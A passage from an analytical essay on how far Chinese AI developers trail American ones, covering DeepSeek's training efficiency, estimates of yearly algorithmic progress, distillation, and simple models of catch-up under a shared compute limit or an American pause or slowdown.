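DeepSeek's own results place V4-Pro three to six months behind the best American models in reasoning, a shorter lag than CAISI's figure of eight months across all subjects. The two figures cover different tests, but the discrepancy is a reason for some caution about the company's other comparisons.

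V4 also runs on Chinese hardware. According to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance*, Huawei demonstrated V4 on its Ascend chips on the day of release. A few months later, *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) described updating all the parameters of V4 models in further training on a large Huawei system. But running a model or training it further takes much less computing than pre-training, so neither example shows that Huawei's chips could have pre-trained V4.

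Moonshot contributed a different kind of saving by adapting Muon for large language models. Muon is an optimiser, the rule that determines how much to adjust each weight after an error. Keller Jordan, a researcher in the United States, and his colleagues introduced it in 2024. In 2025 Moonshot reported that a model trained with Muon needed about half as much compute as one trained with the usual optimiser. DeepSeek then adopted Muon for V4 and said that it made training faster and more stable. Because DeepSeek is a competitor and V4 is its most important model, its decision to use Muon supports Moonshot's claim better than Moonshot's own tests do, though it doesn't confirm the exact saving.

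Moonshot's models have also done well against American open-weight models in independent comparisons. SemiAnalysis wrote that Kimi K2.6 still beat Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra at coding. But better methods may not fully explain Moonshot's results, given the White House's claim about the American chips behind Kimi K3.

### Whether DeepSeek beat the trend

All good developers become more efficient over time, so a model that costs less than last year's best models may be normal for its date. Amodei made this argument in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025). He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year. He also thought that V3 was weaker than the best American models by about the equivalent of a twofold difference in compute. Multiplied together, these estimates imply that V3 would have been on trend at one-eighth the cost of a year-old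 American model.

Amodei said Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If it cost between $30 million and $60 million, the trend predicts a cost of about $3.8 million to $7.5 million for V3. DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million is within that range.

Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek and wrote the essay to defend export controls, so the table below checks his estimate by applying his fourfold rate to three American models. The last column shows how much more an earlier model should have cost if it was as good as V3.

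| Earlier American model | Time before V3 | Compute or cost, relative to V3 | V3's ability by comparison | Expected at Amodei's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | About 12 months, by date of training | 5 to 11 times | Weaker, according to Amodei | 4 times |
| GPT-4o | 7 months | About 12 times (speculative) | Similar on DeepSeek's tests | 2.2 times |
| Llama 3 70B | 8 months | About 2 times | Clearly better | 2.5 times |

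Compared with Sonnet, V3 is about on trend after adjusting for its lower ability. A comparison with GPT-4o would put V3 ahead of the trend by a factor of about five, but that figure depends on Epoch AI's guess about GPT-4o's compute. The factor falls to less than three if V3 was weaker than GPT-4o by the factor of two that Amodei suggested. V3 also looks better than the trend when compared with Llama 3 70B, though Meta may not have been using the most efficient methods of the time.

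V3 was probably on the trend or somewhat ahead of it. A more precise answer would require training figures that American companies don't publish. Even the most favourable of these comparisons shows only a one-time advantage, not that DeepSeek improves faster every year.

A follower could catch up during a pause without beating the trend in falling compute requirements. If the compute needed to reach a given level falls fourfold a year, a company that starts a year after the leader can reach the leader's old level with a quarter of the compute. V3 is good evidence that this happens, but much weaker evidence that a company with few chips could then overtake a leader that is still training.

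### Whether a shortage of chips makes developers more inventive

After R1 appeared, some analysts argued that American export controls had backfired. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggested that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by pushing its engineers to get more out of the chips they had.

In V3, for example, the experts were spread over many servers, and the chips would otherwise have spent about as much time exchanging data as calculating. DeepSeek's engineers wrote a scheduling system, DualPipe, which lets the chips exchange data for one batch of text while they calculate on another. They also limited each token to experts on at most four servers and reserved part of each chip for handling communication. A company with faster links between its chips would have had less need for this work, so some of DeepSeek's ingenuity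 went into overcoming a handicap that American companies didn't have.

Anson Ho of Epoch AI considers whether the pressure makes such companies more inventive overall. A company short of compute has a stronger reason to try risky ideas that could save a lot of it. A leading company may prefer proven methods, because a failed training run would cost it far more. Ho nevertheless thinks that companies with plenty of compute probably find new methods faster, for three reasons:

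- Testing whether an idea works at a large scale takes a lot of compute, so richer companies can try more ideas.
- Richer companies can hire better researchers. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Even after adjusting for the cost of living, the American salaries are around twice as high.
- Modern language models based on the transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI.

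The last reason is weaker than it looks. Google's researchers trained their largest original transformer on eight chips, so lack of compute alone would not have stopped a smaller group from inventing the architecture. But the first reason has become stronger since then, because models have grown much larger.

A shortage of chips probably changes what researchers work on more than how fast they make discoveries. DeepSeek has concentrated on memory, communication and low-precision arithmetic, where its hardware held it back most. If the shortage had made Chinese companies much more inventive in general, their lag should have shrunk steadily while the compute gap stayed about the same, but the lag hasn't done so. DeepSeek is also unusual. Many other Chinese companies faced the same shortage and produced nothing comparable to V3, and people rarely cite them in this debate.

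### American use of the same methods

Amodei expected American companies to adopt any DeepSeek methods they hadn't already discovered and use them in training runs costing billions of dollars. Thinking Machines Lab has openly done this on a smaller scale with its Inkling model, which follows V3's design. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model from the American chip designer AMD, cites the reports on DeepSeek's V2, V3 and V4, but the citations alone don't show how much AMD borrowed.

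American chip companies also worked on software for running DeepSeek's models. V4 ran poorly on AMD's software at first, but SemiAnalysis found that AMD's engineers had made it much faster within a month. SemiAnalysis had to fix some of Nvidia's code for V4, and Nvidia accepted the fix.

The US and China were already moving in the same direction on low-precision arithmetic. Before DeepSeek published V3, Nvidia had announced that its Blackwell chips would scale 8-bit numbers in small groups. DeepSeek noted the similarity to its own design, which it hoped would be useful for future work.

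Outsiders don't know which of DeepSeek's methods OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use, or whether they found similar ones first, but all three can read its reports and inspect its weights for free. A method could therefore give DeepSeek a lasting advantage over them only if it is unpublished or helps most on inferior hardware. The four techniques that made DeepSeek famous were all public by the end of 2024.

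## Catching up under a shared limit on training compute

If both countries accepted the same limit on training compute, published methods such as DeepSeek's would help the follower catch up mainly if the leader couldn't use them to train a stronger model.

### A simple model of the catch-up

A small model shows how much this matters. Its numbers are round and illustrative, and it treats each country as a single developer. It has three inputs:

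- *k* is the leader's compute advantage in one training run. If *k* is 10, the leader's best model took ten times as much compute as the follower's.
- *c* is the factor by which the follower's training compute grows each year.
- *g* is the factor by which algorithmic efficiency grows each year. (The formula in the first section used the same letter for the starting gap in months.)

Both developers start with equally good methods. Governments set the limit at the amount of compute the leader used to train its best model, so the follower can greatly increase its training compute while the leader can't increase its own.

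Suppose the leader's best model stays fixed, perhaps because the agreement limits capability as well as compute. The follower's effective compute grows by a factor of *c* × *g* each year, and the follower draws level once that growth has made up the factor *k*:

years to catch up with a fixed leader = ln *k* ÷ (ln *c* + ln *g*)

With *k* = 10 and *c* = 2, the follower catches up in about 15 months if efficiency triples each year and in about 11 months if it grows sixfold. In the first case, the follower needs only about a quarter of the leader's training compute by then, because better methods make up the rest.

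Now suppose the agreement limits only compute, and the leader may retrain its model at the limit whenever it has better methods. The leader's effective compute then also grows by a factor of *g* each year. Efficiency growth appears on both sides and cancels out:

years to catch up with a leader that retrains = ln *k* ÷ ln *c*

With the same numbers, the follower needs about 40 months to catch up, however fast methods improve, because it must be able to carry out a training run as large as the leader's. The leader's compute advantage falls from 10 to 1 at the start to 5 to 1 after one year and 2.5 to 1 after two.

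Efficiency gains that both sides share don't close the gap. A cap closes it if the cap holds back the leader while the follower can still advance. If the leader's model is frozen, the leader can't advance at all, but if only compute is limited, it can still improve its methods.

Under a freeze in place, each country could retrain with only as much compute as it had already used, so *c* would be 1 and the leader would keep its tenfold advantage indefinitely. A freeze on capability would also preserve the gap.

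The follower's supply of chips matters most when the leader can retrain:

| Yearly growth in the follower's compute | Fixed leader, *g* = 3 | Fixed leader, *g* = 6 | Leader retrains at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 months | 15 months | Never |
| 1.4 times | 19 months | 13 months | 82 months |
| 2 times | 15 months | 11 months | 40 months |
| 5 times | 10 months | 8 months | 17 months |

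The fivefold rate is about how fast compute for the largest training runs has grown each year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The 1.4-fold rate is roughly how fast a follower's compute would grow from cheaper chips alone. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, cite evidence that the computing power a dollar buys in machine-learning chips doubles about every two years. A follower that can't buy the best chips may fall short of that rate. A yearly doubling is a guess between the fivefold and 1.4-fold rates.

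The value *k* = 10 is also rough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, at least five times the 2 × 10²⁵ estimated for the largest Chinese language models. The gap between companies' total computing budgets is more than tenfold in some comparisons.

According to an Institute for Progress estimate summarised by ChinaTalk, a 16-fold advantage in compute is worth about 13 months, which implies that effective compute grows about 13-fold a year. This is close to the 12-fold growth in the model, where compute doubles and efficiency grows sixfold each year. But the model leaves out the time needed to test new methods and finish a training run, so real catch-up would take some months longer.

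### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues describe the same pattern without assuming particular growth rates. More efficient training has an access effect, in which a given level of performance costs less and so more developers can reach it. It also has a performance effect, in which a given budget buys better performance, including for the developer with the largest budget.

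For example, training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021, so more people could afford it (the access effect). Someone who still had $1,000 to spend in 2021 could also train a better program than in 2017 (the performance effect).

Pilz and colleagues illustrate the consequences by comparing a large company, a medium-sized company and an individual. As training becomes more efficient, the large company is the first to build a model with some new ability. The medium-sized company manages it later and the individual last, but by then the large company has a better model. An ability can therefore spread to nearly everyone while the leader stays ahead.

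Smaller developers do catch up if performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a richer developer gains almost nothing from better methods. The performance effect fades near such a ceiling, but the access effect continues.

Pilz and colleagues were writing about technical and practical ceilings, but a legal limit on capability would work in much the same way, because the leader could not advance past it while the follower's costs kept falling. A limit on compute would preserve the performance effect, since the leader could still get better performance from the same amount of compute. For the same reason, *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments would have to lower a compute limit over time for it to keep preventing dangerous models.

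Even a capability limit might not make the two sides equal in practice. Pilz and colleagues point out that a small advantage can matter a lot in direct competition, such as financial trading or a lawsuit. A follower whose model is only a few per cent worse than the leader's may still lose.

### Estimates of yearly efficiency growth

Researchers disagree widely about *g*, partly because they measure different things.

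The usual starting point is Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text and measured how well each model predicted the next token. They started from a formula in which a model's error falls as it gets more parameters (*N*) and more training tokens (*D*):

error = *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

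They then assumed that better methods act like extra parameters and data, growing by a constant percentage each year, and fitted the growth rates to the results. The compute needed for a given error halved about every 8.4 months, so efficiency grew about 2.7-fold a year, which people usually round to three. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months for the halving time, which corresponds to growth of 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year.

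This estimate covers only pre-training and ends before the first reasoning models. Two other studies that used different data got similar figures:

- Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that the time needed to train a model to the level of OpenAI's GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is about 2.5-fold a year.
- Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test. Methods shared across the industry cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or about 3.5-fold a year.

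In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) got a higher figure by measuring general capability. They used the method behind Epoch's Capabilities Index to put 179 models on one scale. To separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute, they compared models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama. Meta had trained the models in each generation in the same way but in different sizes, so the differences between them showed the effect of compute alone.

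Capability rose by about 0.168 units for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. Among the most capable models of each period, it also rose by 0.297 units a year that compute couldn't explain. Dividing one by the other gives the yearly growth in efficiency:

*g* = e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The result depends heavily on which Llama models are used. The first generation gives fivefold growth, the second fourfold, and Llama 3.1 twentyfold, and the authors don't know why. When they include statistical uncertainty, their range is 1 (no improvement) to 50.

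The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI. For MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a researcher took a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis index and, for each score, found the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. The researcher then fitted a line through those models to estimate how fast the required compute was falling. Across all the scores, the median rate was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was about 60-fold. The researcher's best guess for the coming year was 20-fold, with an 80% chance of a figure between 2 and 200.

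MIRI measured catch-up progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed to match a capability that someone has already reached. In principle, this is the best kind of estimate for a follower trying to match a fixed leading model, but the data are poor. The estimated rate was about 30,000-fold a year using one score and about twofold using another, because a few unusual models can determine the result.

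A commenter on the full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that two large, inefficient models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, had made later models look too good. When the researcher removed both, the median was still 16× per year and the average was 44×. The commenter accepted this result but still thought the figures were too high, partly because newer models are more closely tuned to the tests. Both agreed that 3× per year was too low for catch-up progress.

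The same post compares two Alibaba models released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, did better than Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance would fall roughly fortyfold a year, but this estimate comes from a single pair of models, chosen because both were unusually efficient for their time.

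In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho reviewed the published estimates, which range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. His best guess is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the rate is between twofold and 50-fold. He has little confidence in any exact number, partly because his own earlier work assumed, incorrectly, that all companies had equally good methods at any given time. Another researcher has argued that correcting this could lower the estimated rate by up to a factor of nine.

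The last column below puts these estimates into the formula for a fixed leader, with *k* = 10 and *c* = 2.

| Source | Yearly growth in efficiency | Time to catch a fixed leader |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | About 3 times | 15 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | About 6 times (1 to 50) | 11 months (40 to 6) |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 times (2 to 50) | 9 months (20 to 6) |
| MIRI | 16 to 60 times | 8 to 6 months |

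The central estimates differ by a factor of 20, but the catch-up times differ by a factor of only about two and a half. Catch-up time depends more on whether the leader may retrain than on which of these estimates is right.

### Counting distillation only once

MIRI's estimate deliberately includes distilled models, which are trained on the outputs of other models. The MIRI researcher argues that developers will normally use existing models to help train new ones, so excluding distilled models would understate how fast developers catch up. In 2025, Ho and colleagues tried to exclude them because distillation hides part of the compute behind a model. But companies often don't reveal whether they distilled a model, so some distilled models probably remained in the data.

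Anyone who uses MIRI's figure should therefore not add a separate gain for distillation, because that would count some of the same gains twice. Suppose distillation is worth four times the compute, as the Institute for Progress figures implied. A follower with a tenfold disadvantage would then effectively have a 2.5-fold one. At MIRI's 16-fold rate, the estimated time to catch a fixed leader would fall from eight months to about three, partly because of the double counting.

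It is more reasonable to combine distillation with the lower estimates, which cover pre-training or mostly exclude distilled models. The time to catch a fixed leader then falls from 15 months to six if efficiency triples each year, or from 11 months to four if it grows sixfold. If the leader retrains, the time falls from 40 months to 16. These shorter times are probably underestimates, because the factor of four for distillation is probably too high. Epoch AI guesses only that distillation narrows a tenfold gap "several times".

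Better data raises a similar problem. Ho thinks that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from cleaner, more specialised or machine-written training data. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the training compute. Such data doesn't spread the way a published method does, because a company can keep it secret, though suppliers may later sell it to rivals. ChinaTalk reports that the newest datasets and reinforcement learning environments often become much cheaper within months, so waiting helps a follower in a way that shared progress in methods does not.

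### Whether efficiency would keep growing under a limit

All these estimates come from years in which training compute was growing fast. Efficiency might grow more slowly if the growth in compute stopped.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the improvements behind the gains since 2012. They removed modern techniques from a small language model one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed. Most techniques saved less than half the compute, and together they accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Earlier estimates put the total gain at about 22,000-fold by 2023.

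Much of the difference seemed to come from improvements that help large models more than small ones. The most important was the switch to the transformer from the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. In their experiments, the transformer was about eight times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching an easy target for prediction error and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one, which took more compute. Developers could therefore have become more efficient each year by using the transformer in larger training runs, without inventing much.

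If that is right, a compute limit would reduce *g* for a leader already at the limit. It would affect the follower less, because the follower could still scale up and collect gains the leader already had. This difference would help the follower when the leader retrains, since efficiency growth would no longer cancel out completely. But the leader would also have started further ahead than a tenfold compute advantage suggests, because its larger training runs already made better use of the same methods.

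The evidence is limited. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with at most 29 million parameters and extrapolated to models that used about 100,000 times the compute of their largest experiments. Ho also points out that in the year before his review, models kept improving without much growth in training compute. He thinks this improvement is easier to explain by better data than by methods that depend on scale.

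Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, give a different reason for a slowdown. They assume that researchers find better methods by running experiments, so progress depends on the compute available for those experiments. They also assume that good ideas get harder to find. In the long run, this gives

growth rate of efficiency = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of experiment compute

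Here λ measures how much additional experiments speed up research, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If experiment compute grows half as fast, efficiency also grows half as fast on a logarithmic scale. A threefold yearly gain in efficiency would fall to about 1.7-fold, and the time to catch a fixed leader would rise from 15 months to 22.

Whether that happens depends on what the limit covers. A limit on the size of a single training run wouldn't stop companies from buying more chips for smaller experiments. In this model, a ban on adding any AI chips would eventually bring efficiency growth close to a halt. But the model leaves out human researchers and AI systems as separate sources of progress. The paper discusses adding human labour, which would weaken the link between compute and efficiency growth.

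### What the leader would keep

The simple model assumes that both developers have the same methods and differ only in the size of their training runs. But the leader would have several other advantages that a limit on training compute wouldn't remove.

#### Compute for experiments

Final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in the one year for which an estimate exists. A limit on those runs would not restrict the other nine-tenths, which the leader could use to find better methods for the next model it trains at the limit.

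The effect could be large if the leader kept those methods secret. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that efficiency has grown about 3.5-fold a year, close to the growth they found in OpenAI's research compute. In their model, this means that a developer with ten times the follower's experiment compute would end up about ten times as efficient if it shared none of its methods. With training runs also ten times as large, it would have 100 times the follower's effective compute. That is a lead of about 22 months if effective compute grows 12-fold a year.

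The measured lag is less than half that, so Chinese developers must be learning many of the leader's methods or finding their own, even though they can run fewer experiments. More compute for experiments probably widens the gap, but by much less than it would if the leader's methods stayed secret.

#### Compute for running models

A country with more chips can run more copies of its models and run them faster. Pilz and colleagues expect this advantage to remain useful to the leader even near a performance ceiling, for example in defending computer networks. If American and Chinese models were equally good and the same size, a 16-fold national advantage in computing power would let the United States run about 16 times as many copies.

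Extra computing can also improve a model's answers, because reasoning models do better when they work on a problem for longer. A limit on training would not stop the leader from giving its models more time. Qwen3-30B-A3B took about a tenth as much compute to train as the older model it beat, but it cost more to use because it wrote many more tokens for each answer. Some gains in training efficiency therefore increase the compute needed to run the model, which could be a problem for a follower with few chips.

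So this advantage would widen the gap in how much each country could do with its models, and probably in how well those models performed on hard tasks, but it would have little effect on the gap between the trained models themselves.

#### Unpublished methods

Mertens and colleagues found that some companies consistently got more out of their compute than others. Compared with a typical small developer, Microsoft, the most efficient large developer in their data, was about 60 times as efficient, and DeepSeek was 2.3 times as efficient. These differences reflect good data and the use of teacher models as well as secret methods. The estimates also come largely from small models, so they don't show that any American company is 60 times as efficient as DeepSeek at the frontier.

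For the best-scoring models, compute explained about 80–90% of performance, partly because it varied so much. The best-scoring model at the end of the study had used almost 5,000 times as much compute as the best one at the start. Under a shared limit, companies would eventually train with similar amounts, and most of the remaining difference in performance would come from methods and data. The 80–90% figure therefore doesn't show that secret methods would give the leader little protection under a limit.

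A secret advantage in efficiency can delay catch-up for a long time. Suppose the leader retrains at the compute limit and its efficiency grows sixfold a year, while the follower's efficiency triples and its compute doubles. The follower's combined gain would also be sixfold, so the gap would not shrink. Once the follower reached the limit, its compute would stop growing and it would fall further behind.

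Such a large and lasting difference seems unlikely between companies that watch each other closely. Mertens and colleagues also found that efficiency varied widely between models from the same company, with a 41-fold difference between models near the top and bottom of the range. If companies had reliable secret methods, their own models should vary less. Unpublished methods probably give the leader an advantage, but an uneven one.

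#### Unreleased models

ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead to account for models that companies have not released. At the rate implied by the Institute for Progress figures, two months of progress multiplies effective compute by about 1.5, so counting those models would raise a tenfold advantage to about 15-fold.

In the simple model, this adds about three months to the catch-up time when the leader stays fixed and efficiency triples each year, and about seven months when the leader retrains and the follower has to make up the difference with compute alone. This advantage doesn't grow by itself, and it would last longest if the leader never released the models.

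#### AI-assisted research

AI models now write code and run experiments for the companies that build them. A leader with better models, and more chips to run them on, could improve its methods faster. In April 2026 Epoch AI called this advantage "maybe noticeable but not game-changing". It expected the advantage to grow within a few years, and thought it could widen the gap even if the difference in compute stayed the same.

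Cunningham and colleagues calculated that AI progress would keep accelerating without more compute or people if each additional point on Epoch's Capabilities Index made research at least 15% more productive. Using reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimated that the gain has been about 9% per point since companies began using coding agents. That is below the threshold, but they think the effect is getting stronger.

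An effect below that threshold can still favour the leader. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were about eight points behind the best closed ones in early 2026. If each point really added 9% to research productivity, a company using the best closed models would be about twice as productive at research as one using the best open models. This is a very rough upper figure, because it relies on engineers' reports and doubling research productivity doesn't double the rate at which efficiency grows. Researchers may end up waiting for chips to run their experiments.

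How much AI-assisted research helped the leader would also depend on the terms of the limit. If the leader could retrain, AI help could lead to better methods and then to a stronger model, which could help more. If its capability had to stay fixed, the models helping with its research would stop improving, and it could only save their discoveries until the limit ended or use them to make models cheaper. Chinese companies can also pay for some of the same help, as Alibaba did when it used Claude to work on its training infrastructure. The leader's advantage in AI-assisted research would therefore come mostly from models it didn't sell access to and from the number of copies it could run.

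## Whether the follower slows when the leader stops

Chinese developers learn a lot from American models and research, so an American slowdown could slow them too. Estimates of how fast China would catch up usually assume instead that Chinese developers keep improving their methods whatever American developers do. People who argue that Chinese progress depends on American work often conclude that the United States could slow down alone and stay ahead.

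### The dependence argument since 2023

In May 2023 Sam Altman warned the US Senate that regulation might slow American companies and let China advance faster. Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding replied in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (Foreign Affairs, 2023), arguing that Chinese developers mostly reproduced and adjusted research published abroad. They compared China to a slower cyclist in the leaders' slipstream, who would probably slow down if the leaders did.

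Chinese researchers had said that China's language models were at least two or three years behind. That was too pessimistic, since a Chinese model passed GPT-4 14 months after GPT-4's release, and the lag has roughly halved since then. Dependence on American research didn't stop Chinese companies from closing much of the gap. But American companies never slowed down during that time, so we can't tell from this record what would happen if they did.

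An October 2026 article in The Economist, reprinted by Hindustan Times, suggests that China might not overtake the United States even if American progress slowed. It compares China to a water-skier, who can briefly go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. The argument relies mainly on distillation, which the article says lets Chinese companies copy much of what American companies achieve with reinforcement learning and related techniques. It says American companies now spend more than half their computing on those techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024.

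mtslive's *America First* spelled out what this would mean for policy. If Chinese progress depends on public American models, slowing those models might slow everyone, without a treaty. The essay admits that this is speculation, and asks for a measure of how much each foreign model owes to American ones.

### How much Chinese companies gain by following

In December 2026, ChinaTalk estimated how far China would lag if it couldn't follow American companies. It started with the six to seven month lag measured by Epoch AI and added the 6.5 months that the Institute for Progress estimates Chinese companies gain from distillation, which gives a lag of 13 to 14 months. ChinaTalk doesn't think Chinese inventions explain the small current lag, since American ones far outnumber them.

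The range of 13 to 14 months excludes the two months that ChinaTalk adds elsewhere for unreleased American models. With those included, China would be about nine months behind now, and more than 15 months behind if it were not following the US.

The estimate also depends heavily on the compute ratio. In the Forethought paper *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that the United States has nine times China's AI compute, but that a leading American company has only about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. The Institute for Progress uses a ratio of 16 to 1. If each doubling of compute is worth 3.25 months, a ratio of 3.5 to 1 predicts a lag of about six months. That is nearly the whole measured lag, so Chinese companies would have gained almost nothing by following.

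Parrack converts the same ratio differently and estimates that an American company with 3.5 times the compute might do research about 1.9 times as fast as an equally capable Chinese one. The advantage in speed is smaller than the advantage in compute because researchers can't divide all their work into experiments that run at the same time. If Chinese companies do research at about half the American speed but have stayed roughly the same distance behind, they must be getting the rest of their progress elsewhere, most likely by learning from American companies.

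The same compute ratio can imply that the follower relies heavily on the leader or hardly at all, depending on whether extra compute gives a company a fixed head start or lets it keep moving faster. The published estimates don't settle which it does.

The autumn 2026 measures against distillation provide more direct evidence. People familiar with Z.ai and Moonshot told Reuters that the measures had slowed both companies, according to The Business Times. One of these people said better safeguards had partly delayed Z.ai's GLM-5.5. Moonshot has attributed Kimi K3's improvement to its own changes in architecture, but the reported slowdowns suggest that outputs from American models were of some use to both companies.

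Moonshot also turned to models from Google and Meta as those from Anthropic and OpenAI became harder to distil. So if Anthropic and OpenAI slowed down but other American companies kept releasing strong models, China might not slow much.

But these measures cut off access to existing American models, which a pause in training wouldn't do by itself.

### If American companies stopped completely

If American companies stopped training, Chinese companies would close the seven-month gap in seven months at their present speed, or in 13 to 14 months if they lost every benefit of following a leader.

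The true figure probably lies between the two, because the existing American models would teach Chinese companies less as the gap closed. A simple formula captures this:

*r* = *r*₀ + (1 − *r*₀) × gap ÷ 7

Here *r* is China's speed as a fraction of the American speed before the halt, and *r*₀ is the speed China would have with nobody to follow. The gap is measured in months of progress at the American speed before the halt. At a gap of seven months, China moves as fast as the United States did, which fits the fairly stable lag of recent years. As the gap shrinks, China's speed falls towards *r*₀. The formula assumes that the benefit of following shrinks in proportion to the gap, which is a guess.

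After a complete American halt, the time China needs to draw level is

months to catch up = 7 × ln(1 ÷ *r*₀) ÷ (1 − *r*₀)

| China's independent speed, *r*₀ | American companies stop | American companies slow to half speed |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | The gap shrinks but never closes | The gap settles at 3.5 months |
| One-quarter | China catches up in 13 months | The gap settles at 2.3 months |
| One-half | 10 months | The gap shrinks towards zero, but China never passes |
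| Three-quarters | 8 months | China catches up in 19 months |
| Full speed | 7 months | 14 months |

The water-skier belongs in the top row because a skier has no engine. Chinese companies do their own research, so they belong in a lower row. In this model, a follower that makes any independent progress eventually catches and passes a leader that has stopped. China's dependence on the leader mostly affects how long that takes and how fast China moves afterwards.

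Parrack's comparison of research speeds suggests that *r*₀ is about one-half, which gives a catch-up time of ten months. Unreleased American models would make it longer. If they were two months ahead of anything on sale, Chinese companies would need about four more months, because they would have to close that gap alone at half speed.

### If American companies slowed down

A partial slowdown differs from a full pause because the United States keeps advancing and keeps producing models that China can learn from. China overtakes only if it can advance on its own faster than the slowed United States. If China can manage about half the old speed alone, the United States could slow to roughly half speed without eventually being passed.

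If American companies slowed to half speed and China depended entirely on their progress, Chinese models would still arrive seven months after American ones. The gap in capability would shrink, however, because seven months of progress at half speed equals 3.5 months at the old speed. Whether the lead had changed would therefore depend on whether it was measured in time or in capability.

How much American companies would slow depends on the restriction. ChinaTalk drew on proposals from the AI Futures Project, Parrack, and Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, and concluded that limits on research inputs such as compute would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it.

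Its main reason is that each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last. Giving up a large share of compute therefore sets a company back fewer steps than one might expect. At 3.25 months per doubling, American companies would lose just over three months of their lead by giving up half their compute. If they gave up three-quarters, they would lose 6.5 months, nearly the entire measured lead, although Chinese companies would have less to copy as the gap shrank.

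That calculation counts the loss once, but Parrack's figures imply that it continues. If 3.5 times the compute makes research 1.9 times as fast, research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute. A company that halves its research compute therefore slows by about 30% and loses about 3.6 months of progress each year. The two methods give similar results for a one-year slowdown but different results for a longer one.

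Parrack is more optimistic than this might suggest, because American companies have compute to spare. They could match Chinese research speed with a fraction of their compute, or devote twice as much to research as China does, and use the rest for safety and security. By the square-root rule, twice the compute would make American research about 1.4 times as fast as China's. The American lead would then grow only if following sped up Chinese research by less than about 40%.

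Parrack therefore wants American companies to use a slowdown to protect their secrets, since a rival that can steal or distil a new model can erase much of the lead at once. A steadier pace might also delay progress less than it appears to. By the time Parrack wrote, failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already set OpenAI back by weeks to months. If slower work prevented some of those problems, its pace should be compared with OpenAI's actual progress, which was below full speed.

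The Institute for Progress prefers a narrower restriction. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest setting thresholds at which automated AI research becomes dangerous. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into safety work or wider use of existing AI. They also want to extend the American lead over China to buy time for managing risks, but aren't certain that pacing would do more good than harm.

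Ordinary safety rules would slow the leader much less than a long pause. Astral Codex Ten estimated in 2025 that testing and disclosure laws would add about 1–2% to the cost of a training run. An American company that could have trained a model ten times as large as China's best could then train one about 9.8 times as large. At 3.25 months per doubling, that is a delay of about three days. An argument that a long pause would lose the lead therefore has very little bearing on rules of this kind.

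### If American companies held back finished models

Delaying releases means Chinese companies see new American models later, but it doesn't slow American companies' development of them. In ChinaTalk's example, following American models is worth about six months of progress to Chinese companies, and releases are delayed by an extra six months. Chinese companies would then miss roughly six months of new models to learn from, so the delay wouldn't necessarily help them overtake. ChinaTalk expects delays to preserve the true American lead and perhaps widen it.

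The formula for China's speed gives a rough idea of how this could happen. Suppose *r*₀ is one-half, the lag starts at seven months, and American companies start holding back every new model for six months. They keep training at full speed, but outsiders get nothing new for the first six months.

| Time since the delay began | Gap to the newest public American model | Gap to the newest private American model |
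|---|---|---|
| Start | 7 months | 7 months |
| 6 months | 2 months | 8 months |
| 1 year | 4 months | 10 months |
| 2 years | 6 months | 12 months |

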